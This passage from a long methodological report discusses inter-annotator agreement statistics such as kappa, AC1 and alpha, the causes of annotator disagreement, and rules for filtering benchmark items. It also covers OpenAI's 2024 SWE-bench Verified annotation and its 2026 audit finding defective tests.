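In the example of equally skilled annotators, a kappa of 0.61 went with 90.5% agreement. McHugh, who credits the older scale to Cohen, treats that kappa as 61% agreement and objects that the scale calls it "substantial" when almost 40% of the data would be faulty.

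McHugh also suggests squaring kappa to estimate how much of the data is accurate, by analogy with a correlation coefficient. For the Korean audit, this gives 0.147² ≈ 0.02, or 2%. But when two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so the 28 splits account for only 28 wrong labels out of 706. The annotators may also have agreed on some wrong labels, but nothing suggests that 98% of all the labels were wrong.

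McHugh's article ends with more cautious advice. It describes a comparison of human and automated inspection of blood samples with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555, and concludes that a laboratory director can't tell from kappa alone whether there is a problem. McHugh recommends reporting both figures, and relying on percentage agreement if the raters are well trained and unlikely to guess. Relying on percentage agreement is risky for benchmarks, because annotators who habitually approve everything also agree often.

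No single cut-off can suit every task, because the accuracy needed to reach a given kappa depends on how common defects are. Under the assumptions of the table of equally skilled annotators, reaching 0.60 takes about 89% accuracy when half the items are defective and 99.4% when 1% are. A fixed threshold would therefore reject good annotators on a benchmark with few defects and accept mediocre ones on a benchmark with many. The right cut-off also depends on what the labels are for. Rough labels may be enough to estimate a defect rate, but not to decide which items to delete without further review.

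The Landis and Koch thresholds make even less sense for AC1. They would label the agreement between the annotators who never read the items "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke say that nobody should apply the labels to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice and adds that kappa and AC1 values can't be compared.

### What to report

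James cites a review of 591 language datasets by Klie and colleagues, who found that many papers report kappa-like coefficients without accounting for lopsided labels, sample size or the annotators' expertise. Papers can easily fix most of this by publishing the full table of labels, which is only four numbers for two annotators and two labels. Readers can then calculate every coefficient in this section. For three or more annotators, the equivalent is a count of items for each combination of labels. If the annotators worked in changing pairs, as in the Korean audit, each pair needs its own table so that readers can see whether one person was much stricter than the rest.

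For the 100 items at the start of this section, a sufficient report would fit in a few lines:

- Labels: both valid 92, only A valid 4, only B valid 3, both invalid 1.
- Rate of "invalid" labels: A 4%, B 5%.
- Agreement: 0.93 overall, 0.96 on "valid" and 0.22 on "invalid".
- Cohen's kappa: 0.19, with a 95% interval of −0.19 to 0.56.
- Timing: the annotators labeled independently, and these figures come from before any discussion.

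Adding AC1 would do no harm, as long as it does not replace the table.

When agreement on the rare label is low and rests on only a few items, the remedy is to collect more items with that label. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* advises people planning a reliability study to balance the expected positive and negative cases. A benchmark designer could do this by mixing in items with known defects, without telling the annotators which ones they are. The share of these items that each annotator catches directly measures how well they find defects. The designer should report these results separately, because a kappa from a half-defective sample will look far better than one from the benchmark itself.

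The timing matters because discussion removes disagreements. If A and B discussed their seven disputed items and settled each one, their final labels would match on all 100 and kappa would be 1. The final labels might well be better than the first ones, but the perfect agreement would come from the discussion, so the earlier kappa of 0.19 is the one that describes the rubric.

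## What disagreement between annotators means

A kappa shows how much annotators disagree but not why, and the right response depends on the reason. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research on annotation managers who blamed low agreement on carelessness and refused to pay many annotators. If the instructions were unclear, hiring new annotators would produce the same disagreement.

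### Four causes of disagreement

Several of the examples below come from natural language inference. In this task, people read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

The simplest cause of disagreement is an annotator's mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an item with two sentences. In the first, little effort was made to convert local people in Asia, despite the Jesuit presence there. In the second, the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has a speaker, so the annotator had probably mixed up two items.

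Annotators who are all paying attention can still disagree because they differ in expertise. Suppose an item uses the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens a losing door from the other two and lets the contestant switch. According to the answer key, switching wins two times in three. Two of three annotators might reject that answer because two doors remain and the odds look even. The key is right, since the first pick wins only one time in three and switching wins the rest of the time.

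When a rubric is unclear, annotators have to invent their own criteria. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool for finding benchmark items relevant to a given use. Its annotators had to judge what was relevant to "detecting emotional support in conversations", and some of their disagreements were about whether classifying the sentiment of a text was close enough. Nobody had defined "relevant", so both answers were reasonable.

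Competent people can read the same words differently. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, gave 100 people a sentence about a person "gliding with a huge parachute" at sunrise and asked whether it entailed that the person was falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty chose entailment and fifty chose neutral.

Harvey and colleagues add a case in which the data lack the information needed for a label, such as a question about a dog's medication dose that omits the dog's weight. In a benchmark review, this is a defect in the item, and an annotator who objects has identified a problem the review is meant to find.

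### Telling the causes apart

No single test separates all four causes, but each leaves a somewhat different pattern:

| Cause | The same person labels the item again | More annotators of the same kind join | Experts discuss the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The label usually changes | The split fades | They quickly agree |
| Gap in expertise | The label usually stays | The split persists, or a wrong majority grows | They agree and can explain why |
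| Unclear rubric | The label may change | The split persists | They agree once someone defines the criterion |
| Competent people differ | The label usually stays | The split persists | They understand each other and still differ |

Annotators' written reasons are often the most useful evidence of what a disagreement means. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 inference items and write a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

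The annotators rejected 221 of their own explanations, and 129 of the 878 distinct labels lost all support. In some cases, the annotators may have been conceding to the others' arguments rather than correcting slips. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 37.6% of the items, but 129 lost labels can affect at most 26%. The higher figure probably counts every item with a rejected explanation.

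A plausible explanation doesn't prove that a label is valid, particularly if a language model wrote the explanation. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four models explain labels for the same 500 items. Three of the models gave reasons for all three labels on every item, while the human annotators had defended an average of 1.76 labels per item. The models then scored the explanations. Discarding low-scoring explanations generally brought the remaining labels closer to the opinions of 100 people, but too strict a cut-off also removed good labels.

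Having the same person label an item twice can show how stable their judgment is. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 200 previously disputed items from four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The workers agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with their own earlier labels only 74.2% of the time. If they had all held the same views but been inconsistent in applying them, the two figures would have been about equal. Inconsistency could therefore account for about 26 of the 33 points of disagreement between workers, leaving 7 or 8 for lasting differences between people.

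Abercrombie and colleagues hoped this method would separate subjective items, on which annotators would disagree with each other but keep their own answers, from ambiguous ones, on which annotators would change their answers. But when two researchers sorted the items by the cause of disagreement, their categories did not explain the agreement patterns. The two researchers also had trouble agreeing on the categories, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task.

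Disagreements that cluster around one criterion suggest an unclear rubric. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about video, reports that most disagreements between its annotators concerned the boundary between two of the benchmark's levels, on items about detecting spatial changes. The guidelines were updated for the next round.

### Disagreement that persists

If careless mistakes caused all disagreement, adding annotators would make the right answer stand out. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this by asking 50 people to rate each of about 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. The ratings for a pair would form a single peak if everyone were estimating the same true value with random error, and two peaks if people held two different views.

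Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted two kinds of curve to some of the ratings for each sentence pair, one with a single hump and one that could have several, and checked which better predicted the rest. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. Most pairs had a single consensus, but for 20% the fitted curve had a substantial second hump. The extra humps generally helped to predict the ratings held back.

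In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they compared two words, 0.41 for two sentences, and 0.56 for a paragraph and a sentence. For example, people broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but disagreed after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, partly because longer texts take more effort to judge.

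Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept their instructions brief on purpose, so a stricter rubric might have removed some of the splits between annotators. One sentence pair depended on whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful, which a rubric could stipulate. They didn't want to do that because they were interested in the inferences people naturally draw. So whether such a split shows an unclear rubric or a real difference in interpretation depends partly on what the designer wants to measure.

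Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 inference items and blocked workers who did badly on hidden test questions with near-unanimous answers. The results show that five labels can be too few to tell a real split from near-agreement. The parachute item and an item about whether a woman wearing headphones was listening to music had both originally received three votes for entailment and two for neutral. With 100 labels, the parachute item was evenly split, but 93 people chose neutral for the headphones item.

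The majority label changed for 32% of the items from MNLI, one of the three source datasets. That rate is high because Nie and colleagues had picked MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators agreed. The changes affect about 5% of the full development set. Even 100 labels did not always settle the majority, since a second group of 100 people chose the same majority label for only 86% of a sample of 200 of these items.

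In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as distinct from errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views can't all be right. Some questions, such as the capital of Italy, do have one correct answer. For the rest, Plank urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels instead of only the majority label.

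VariErr, which Plank co-wrote, is partly a reply to the risk of treating every difference between annotators as variation rather than error. Removing the labels that annotators no longer defended raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. The average number of labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so error accounted for only some of the variety. Removing labels that the other annotators rejected raised alpha to 0.69, partly because deleting unpopular labels is bound to raise agreement.

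*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) extends the case to data on which of two model responses people prefer. It cites an analysis of two such datasets in which people disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. People can reasonably prefer different responses, so these figures are weak evidence of how often experts should differ over a factual answer key.

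### How the rubric changes agreement

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians agree more when they judge a medical answer as a whole or sentence by sentence. They paired each of 100 patient questions from a health app with answers from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, making 300 question-answer pairs. Three physicians from a group of six judged each pair on correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks. In the sentence format, they rated up to six sentences per answer and could see the full answer.

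| Criterion | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

The last column gives one figure for sentences scored on a three-point scale and another for those scores combined into a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. Both figures are Randolph's kappa, which, like the older coefficient S, assumes that random raters would use every label equally often.

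Bologna and colleagues suggest that the better format depends on where the evidence for a rating is found. A physician can often check a factual claim from one sentence, but whether a sentence is relevant depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Judging risks requires noticing what an answer leaves out, which neither format makes easy. When the six physicians rated six whole answers a second time, they repeated their own rating 97% of the time for correctness but only 47% for risks. These figures come from only 36 repeated ratings per criterion, but they suggest that stable differences of opinion between physicians don't fully explain the low agreement on risks.

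The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks. In the sentence format, average correctness scores ranged from 0.93 for Llama to 0.99 for the physicians' answers. If these are the shares of answers judged correct, raters who marked answers "correct" at those rates without reading them would get a Randolph's kappa of about 0.87 on the yes-or-no version, close to the reported 0.88.

The format also changed the scores. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers, but 0.99 when they judged each sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers favored the models' longer responses. Those raters may also have penalized omissions, which are harder to notice one sentence at a time. The higher agreement doesn't show which score is more accurate.

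Annotators took about 460 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence, compared with 239 seconds to rate it as a whole. Rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the answer as a whole, and the results correlated strongly with those from rating six sentences.

These physicians were grading responses, but a similar division of labor seems sensible for checking benchmark items. Reviewers can check a worked solution line by line, while the clarity of a question depends on all of its wording. Designers should be wary of choosing a format just because it raises agreement. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and switched to longer passages to improve agreement. A stereotype repeated three times in a passage then counted only once, although repetition may affect a jury.

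### The case for removing disputed items

Designers often drop items on which annotators disagree. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A score needs one right answer for each item.
2. Disputed items lack one right answer.
3. Therefore, designers should remove disputed items.

The first premise is true of a grader that compares each response with a single key, but other graders can accept several answers or compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human opinion. Every score needs a rule, fixed in advance, for what earns credit.

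When annotators disagree about an item, it often still has a single right answer. The Monty Hall problem has a right answer no matter how many annotators reject it, and an annotator's careless mistake doesn't make a clear item ambiguous. Disputed items are worth investigating, but only some will turn out to have no single right answer.

Even when both premises hold, the question doesn't necessarily have to be removed, because a designer may be able to rewrite it. Removing questions can also shrink a benchmark considerably. *DatBench* (2026), a collection of tests for models that process images and text, first flagged items that every model tested had failed. It then had another model check them for ambiguity, wrong answer keys and unreadable images, and discarded the items that this model flagged. This removed 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-written questions.

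All the original models had failed the discarded items, so removing those items could only raise their scores. A model that scored 30% on the original set would score about 40% on the 75.7% of items that remained (0.30 / 0.757). The new score is fairer if the discarded items were faulty, but inflated if they were just hard. *DatBench* accepts the risk of losing some valid hard items.

Removing ambiguous questions is sometimes worthwhile even when clear ones are lost too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses pairs of questions to test whether models' written reasoning is honest. If a question is ambiguous, a model's answers can be inconsistent without its reasoning being dishonest. In a hand-checked sample, the paper's filter caught 45 of 56 ambiguous cases but also removed 73 clear ones. Losing clear questions only made the test smaller, while keeping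 ambiguous ones could have made honest reasoning look dishonest.

Removing items that annotators disagree on is harder to defend when people will use the model on such cases. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested two families of models on classifying social media content. The larger models tended to do best where annotators agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where annotators disagreed. A content-moderation team that relied on a benchmark restricted to agreed items could therefore choose the wrong model.

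Such a benchmark may also contain only a small part of the original task. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the turns. In a yes-or-no version of the task, a language-model judge scored 0.93 on the turns with full agreement and 0.755 on those where no label had a majority. Still, disputed items are not always the hardest for models. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared 29 models on three datasets and found that annotator disagreement and model confidence were correlated, but not in a steady or linear way.

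Designers can also hide a dispute by pressing annotators to agree. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, note that experts' agreement on SummEval, a benchmark of rated summaries, rose from 0.413 to 0.713 in a second round. The experts may have corrected mistakes, or they may have deferred to a confident colleague. To tell these explanations apart, a designer could have new experts rate a sample without seeing any earlier scores.

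### Alternatives to removal

Accepting several answers works well when a question has a few clear readings, each with its own answer. But it also raises the score from random guessing. If a benchmark accepted every label that VariErr's annotators still defended, an average of 1.5 of the three possible labels per item, random guessing would score 50% instead of 33%.

A second option is to score a model against the distribution of human labels. Nie and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If p is the share of people who chose each label, q is the model's probability for that label, and m is the average of p and q, then, summing over the labels,

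distance = √[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)]

On the parachute item, a model that is certain of entailment has a distance of 0.56 from the human distribution, while one that splits its probability evenly between entailment and neutral has a distance of 0. On the headphones item, a model certain of neutral is much closer, at 0.19. Across the three datasets, even the best models in the 2020 study were about 3.5 to 5 times as far from the original 100 people as a second group of 100 was.

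*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) also checks whether models are less certain about items that people disagree on more. A model could pass that test and still underestimate how much people disagree.

Measuring the distribution of labels precisely takes many annotators. If people are evenly split between two labels, the standard error of the share choosing one is 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with 100. Distributions are also the wrong target for factual questions. If two-thirds of annotators got the Monty Hall puzzle wrong, a model could match their distribution perfectly by giving the wrong answer a probability of two-thirds. Comparing a model's distribution with the annotators' suits tasks where the goal is to predict human judgment, such as how readers will interpret a sentence.

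A marked set of uncertain items is the better choice for most factual benchmarks. Designers can leave unresolved items out of the main score, as HLE-Verified did, but publish them with every annotator's label and reasons. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank compare a similar practice to a court that issues one binding ruling and records the dissents. If an expert later settles an item, the designers can move it back into the main set. Until then, they can score the uncertain items separately to check whether leaving them out changed the ranking of models.

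## From labels to a decision: SWE-bench Verified and its audits

After annotators label an item, somebody has to decide whether to keep it, and three annotators will often disagree. The rule for combining their labels can matter as much as the rubric. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is an unusually well-documented case. In 2024 OpenAI discarded every task that even one annotator had seriously objected to, and it published its rubric and the annotators' labels. Eighteen months later, OpenAI audited part of the benchmark and found serious defects in about a sixth of the 500 tasks.

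### Rules for combining labels

Suppose three annotators independently check 1,000 items, of which 100 are defective. Each annotator flags a defective item 80% of the time and wrongly flags a sound item 10% of the time. If the designer discards every item that anyone flags, a defect survives only when all three annotators miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Under a majority vote, it also survives when exactly one annotator notices it:

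0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 10.4%

The same arithmetic gives the share of sound items that each rule discards:

| Discard an item if | Defects missed | Sound items discarded | Defective share of the items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone flags it | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| A majority flag it | 10.4% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| All three flag it | 48.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Any-flag filtering removes nearly every defect but also discards 244 of the 900 sound items. A designer with thousands of candidate items can accept that loss, but one whose experts spent hours writing each question probably can't. The loss also grows with the number of annotators. With ten annotators who have the same error rates, the filter would discard 65% of the sound items, whereas a majority vote generally becomes more accurate as annotators are added.

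In adjudication, another reviewer would settle the 291 items on which these annotators split. An adjudicator who never erred would reduce missed defects to 0.8% and discarded sound items to 0.1%, better than any of the voting rules. But an adjudicator who was only as accurate as the annotators, and who judged each disputed item afresh, would leave 10.4% of defects missed and 2.8% of sound items discarded, the same as a majority vote. Adjudication therefore improves on a majority vote only if the adjudicator has more skill, time or evidence than the annotators had.

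*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers programming languages other than Python, adjudicated labels without a third person. Two annotators labeled each of 2,456 tasks, then reviewed each other's work and agreed on a final label. A separate team compared the outsourced labels with its own reference answers and required at least 80% accuracy for each language. The benchmark kept 1,632 tasks.

All these figures assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. If annotators all missed the same one defect in ten, even any-flag filtering would miss at least 10% of defects.

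### The 2024 rubric

SWE-bench, the benchmark that OpenAI set out to clean, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts with an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. A coding agent, a model that can read and edit files, receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The benchmark grades the agent's edits by running tests that the agent never sees, which are small programs that check how the code behaves. Some tests come from the change that originally fixed the issue, and the rest check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

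The tests cause trouble because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user points out that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether they have missed anything. To pass the tests, an agent has to make the function warn that the setting is deprecated, using the exact wording of the original fix. The project's developers chose that wording in a discussion the agent can't read.

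The rubric, published as OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, has one scale for the issue and one for the tests:

| Rating | Is the issue clear? | Would the tests accept every reasonable solution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | The tests cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible interpretation | The tests may reject some unusual solutions |
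| 2 | The issue is vague, and it is unclear what would count as success | The tests may reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | The issue is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check for something else |

Each rating came with an example from a real project. The scikit-learn task illustrated a 2 for clarity and a 3 for the tests. Annotators had to explain both ratings in at least 100 characters, estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for the task, report any other major problem, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

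For the first scale, OpenAI asked annotators to imagine an engineer who had the code and the issue but couldn't ask questions. It told them not to follow external links or read the discussion below the issue, since the agent would see neither. For the second scale, annotators studied the original fix and its tests. OpenAI told them to look for tests that depend on a function name, variable name or error message that doesn't appear in the issue.

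The instructions had two weaknesses. First, annotators were asked to look through the original fix before reading the issue, and a vague issue can seem clear to someone who has already seen the fix. Second, the second scale mainly covered tests that reject good solutions. Annotators who noticed that the tests would accept a bad solution had to report it under "other major issues".

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers experienced in Python. Its own engineers first labeled 50 tasks carefully, then used them to train and test the recruits, who had to pass to take part. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know the code. Each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks received labels from three developers.

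### What the any-flag rule removed

For each task, OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings on each scale. It discarded the task if the rating on either scale was 2 or 3, or if anyone had reported another major problem. By these ratings, 38.3% of tasks had an unclear issue and 61.1% had unfair tests. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 539. For the final 500, it included as many of the longer tasks as possible and chose the others at random.

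OpenAI acknowledged that this rule was probably overzealous. The scores of GPT-4o, its leading model at the time, give some idea of how many of the discarded tasks were usable. With the same software around it, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. If the 500 tasks represent the 31.7% that survived, its score on the discarded tasks was

(16 − 0.317 × 33.2) / 0.683 = 8%

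GPT-4o did far worse on the discarded tasks, as we would expect if most were defective, but it still solved some.

The rule also changed what the benchmark measures. Annotators estimated that about 377 of the original 1,699 tasks (22.2%) would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 (about 12%) are in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37% of the shorter tasks. Larger changes tend to come with more tests, any of which may require something the issue doesn't mention. Annotators may also find more to object to when they have more to check. Whatever the reason, a high score on SWE-bench Verified mostly reflects success on short, clearly described repairs.

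### How far the annotators agreed

OpenAI's announcement gives no agreement statistic, but in *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) calculated one from the released labels. They reduced each rating to a yes-or-no verdict, grouping 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the clarity of the issue, though the paper later gives the second figure as 0.21.

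*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) used the same labels to build a collection of tasks on which all three annotators agreed. The three annotators gave the same verdict on 1,110 of the 1,699 tasks for clarity and on 981 for the tests. Observed agreement, the share of annotator pairs who gave the same verdict, was 77% for clarity and 72% for the tests. Alpha is nevertheless lower for clarity because annotators rarely called an issue unclear, which is an instance of the prevalence problem. Oliva and colleagues chose alpha partly because they believed it avoids this problem, but with 5,097 labels it is practically the same as Fleiss' kappa, which has the problem too.

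These figures also show how much depended on the rule for combining labels:

| Discard a task if | Unfair tests | Unclear issue |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone flags it | 1,038 (61%) | 651 (38%) |
| A majority flag it | about 650 (38%) | about 190 to 250 (11–15%) |
| All three flag it | 321 (19%) | 61 (4%) |

The middle row is reconstructed from the alphas and the counts of unanimous tasks. Using the same labels, OpenAI could have reported that 4% or 38% of the issues were unclear.

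Oliva and colleagues also found low agreement when they applied the rubric to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection. Their seven annotators, all software-engineering researchers, first spent a week studying OpenAI's labels and discussing difficult cases. Two people then labeled each task. Over seven weeks and about 882 hours, their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity and from −0.01 to 0.39 for the tests. Agreement on the tests was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they reached a project they didn't know well. Lack of expertise in each project probably explains some of the disagreement, but the rubric also leaves a lot to judgment. Two careful engineers can differ over whether a rejected solution is "unusual", which is scored 1 and keeps the task, or "perfectly reasonable", which is scored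 2 and removes it.

Even tests that all three annotators approved could be flawed. Before using the labels, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* screened for tasks whose tests had unanimous approval but required an exact error message that the issue didn't give. The screening removed 148 tasks, a few of them perhaps because the two researchers doing it couldn't agree. That is up to 22% of the 660 tasks with unanimously approved tests. The rubric had specifically warned annotators about error messages.

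### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best models were solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI ran o3, released the previous year, 64 times on the benchmark and audited the 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem that any of them flagged. This combines any-flag review with adjudication: the extra reviewers catch more defects, and the second team removes false alarms.

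OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious defects in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of one particular solution.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 7 tasks (5.1%) had various problems.

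One of the too-narrow tests belongs to a task about pylint, a tool for checking Python code. In the issue, a user asks for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original change added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function by that name fails because the import fails before the tests can check its diagrams.

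The too-wide example comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One of its functions finds whole numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function sometimes leaves out the solution zero. But the original change also fixed two other problems in the function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported problem but failed the tests for the other two.

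The 82 defective tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. A model can pass an unfair test if it guesses the missing detail or has memorized it. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

A later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), suggests that the true figure is higher. The researchers had two language models compare the issue with the tests for all 500 tasks. Both models judged the tests too demanding in 117 tasks, or 23%. The researchers then had a model loosen the requirements that the issues didn't state, and reran 2,186 failed solutions to these tasks from 30 leading submissions. Of these, 61% passed. Some of those solutions may be wrong, because loosening any test allows more solutions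 to pass. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed solutions passed. If all the newly passing solutions to the flagged tasks were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

### Why an earlier estimate was lower

In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for the tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved, the figure is 10%.

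OpenAI's figure is higher because its reviewers found defects in 59% of the tasks they examined, compared with 35% for Brand and Denain, and not because they examined more tasks. At a rate of 35%, 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would have been invalid, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Sampling error may explain part of the difference, since Brand and Denain's sample of 40 gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 50%. Leniency on their part probably doesn't explain it, because they deliberately judged strictly to get an upper limit. For example, they counted a task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. They did, however, cite the original screening by three annotators as a reason to expect few errors.

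OpenAI's auditors had several advantages over the annotators of 2024. There were twice as many of them per task, a second team checked their findings, and they concentrated on the tasks most likely to be defective. To recognize a narrow test, an annotator in 2024 had to imagine a different correct solution and work out whether it would pass. The auditors could look at actual solutions by o3, which by 2026 had attempted each task up to 64 times. If many of these solutions fix the reported bug but fail because of the same missing function name, the defect is hard to overlook. OpenAI used the attempts to choose which tasks to audit, but it doesn't say how many of them the auditors read.

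*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much reading agents' attempts adds to reading the tasks themselves. It describes two reviews of a related benchmark. In the first, software compared each task's instructions with its tests and original solution, and a person checked the results. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, a language model examined failed attempts by four agent setups and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first review had missed. One of these tasks involved listing the applications on a Mac. Two agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". Reading the attempts couldn't have replaced reading the tasks, since 146 tasks were flagged only in the first review.

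An audit that starts from failures is also hard to generalize. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that tests wrongly rejected correct solutions in 74% of the SWE-Gym tasks that no attempt solved, but in only 19.5% of those solved at least once. Applying OpenAI's 59.4% to all 500 tasks would therefore give far too high a total. An audit of failures also tends to overlook tests that are too weak, because a wrong solution that passes isn't recorded as a failure.

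### How many defects each annotator caught

The results of the 2024 filter and the 2026 audit can be combined to estimate how well the original annotators did. Suppose that 60% of the 1,699 tasks were defective, that each annotator caught a share c of the defects, and that the annotators' errors were independent. The filter kept 31.7% of the tasks, and 16.4% of those turned out to be defective. The share of defective tasks that got through was then

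0.317 × 0.164 / 0.60 = 0.087

A defective task gets through only if all three annotators miss it. If each annotator catches a fraction c of the defects, then (1 − c)³ = 0.087 and c is about 0.56. The same assumptions imply that each annotator wrongly flagged about 13% of the sound tasks, and that the filter as a whole discarded about a third of them.

Nobody knows the true share of defective tasks, but GPT-4o's scores give some support to 60%. If defective tasks were impossible and sound ones were equally hard whether OpenAI kept or discarded them, then GPT-4o solved about 40% of the sound tasks. Its 8% score on the discarded tasks would then mean that a fifth of those were sound, making about 60% of all tasks defective. The estimated catch rate doesn't depend much on this share. It is 53% if half the tasks were defective and 58% if 70% were.

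The assumption that errors are independent and equally likely is more doubtful, and the released labels contradict it. With a catch rate of 56%, all three annotators should have flagged about 10% of the tasks, but all three flagged 19% for their tests alone. Some defects must have been obvious and others hard to see, which means the average catch rate was higher than 56%. For example, if annotators caught half of the defects 90% of the time and the other half 44% of the time, the same number would have survived, but the average catch rate would be 67%.

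The catch rate could also be lower, because the 16.4% is a minimum. If the language models' 23% is closer to the truth, the catch rate falls to 50%. But annotators may have noticed some of these defects and tolerated them. An annotator who saw `get_annotation` in the tests might have thought that most engineers would write such a function and given the task a 1. The rubric allowed that, so the task would have stayed in even though nobody had overlooked the defect.

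With a catch rate of 56% per annotator, a majority vote would have missed 41% of the defects, while OpenAI's strict any-flag rule would have missed 9%. Even the strict rule could not catch defects that none of the three annotators recognized or considered serious.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and published the results in July. By then, the best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

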